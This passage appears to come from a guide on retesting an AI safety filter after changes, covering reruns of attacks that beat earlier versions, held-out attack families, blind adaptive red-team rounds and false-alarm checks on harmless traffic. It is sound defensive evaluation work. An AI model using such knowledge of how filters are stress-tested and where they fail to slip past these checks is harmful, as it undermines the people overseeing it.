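Developers should test the filter again after any change to its training data, threshold, stages or generator. They should save the old version so that testers can run the old and new versions on the same cases, with each version's threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate.

1. Old failures: Rerun every attack that beat an earlier version, and report the ones used in training separately, since the filter may have memorised them. Include new requests that use the same tactics. Rerun the rest of the test set too, family by family, and count the new misses as well as the repairs. If misses in a family fall from 24 to 10, the new version may have fixed 14 and broken none, or fixed 20 and broken 6.

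2. Held-out families: Test on at least one. Once developers have used a family's failures to repair the filter, it is no longer held out, and they need to replace it.

3. Fresh adaptive attacks: Assign attackers at random to the old or new version without telling them which they have, and give both groups the same time and tools. Include some people who took no part in earlier rounds, because experienced attackers may return to familiar tactics. Record how serious each failure is as well as how long it took to find.

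4. False alarms: Measure these on recent everyday traffic that played no part in setting the threshold, and on harmless requests from the specialist users most likely to be blocked. Include harmless requests in the disguises that the filter has just trained on, and compare the results with the old version's.
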